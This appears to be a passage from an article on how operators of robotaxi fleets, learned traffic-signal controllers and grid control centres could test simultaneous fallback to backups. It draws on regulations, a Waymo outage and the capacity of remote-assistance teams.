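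Whether a learned signal controller counts as a safety component under the EU AI Act is debatable. The Act's preamble describes such components as protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function, which fits a shield better than a policy that sets green times. The Act leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules. It does not prescribe a test in which many systems need their backups at once.

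North American grid operators already have to practise one kind of fallback. Reliability standard EOP-008 requires each control centre to test its backup arrangements annually, including the changeover time and at least two hours of operation on the backup. Each centre can do this on its own, so the test does not show what would happen if several had to switch at once. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), but this guidance does not require anyone to run a test.

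### What operators would have to show

*Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) quotes Lurie's demand to "prove it before you deploy it." San Francisco's agencies had already told the state commission what proof might involve. They want companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and test them in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because the company had already identified improvements.

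A convincing test would start with one shared cause and count how many controllers it affects. If all 800 cars in the example requested help in the same minute, a team that answers 100 requests a minute would take eight minutes to reach the last car. Reaching every car within two minutes would require four times the capacity, or software that cuts the number of requests to a quarter. The test should also cut some of the mobile connections and the power at a depot, since a real outage may do both.

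The operator would also have to show where the cars wait. A car can wait at the kerb for an hour without doing much harm, but it should not stop in front of a fire station even for a minute. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop, which would exclude pausing in a live traffic lane. Regulators need the location and duration of each stop to check compliance. Waymo has released the total for the December outage, but treats the detailed records as confidential.

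For traffic signals and grids, the equivalent test would disable a shared data link and let all the learned controllers switch to their fallbacks at once. Engineers would measure queues across the road network, or voltage and frequency across the grid, during the changeover and again when the learned controllers resume control.

A growing fleet would need to be tested more than once. Waymo's weekly rides rose from more than 400,000 in February 2026 to more than 500,000 in November. If the fleet in the example grew from 800 to 1,000 cars and the team still answered 100 requests a minute, 500 cars would be driving, as before, and 200 more would be waiting.
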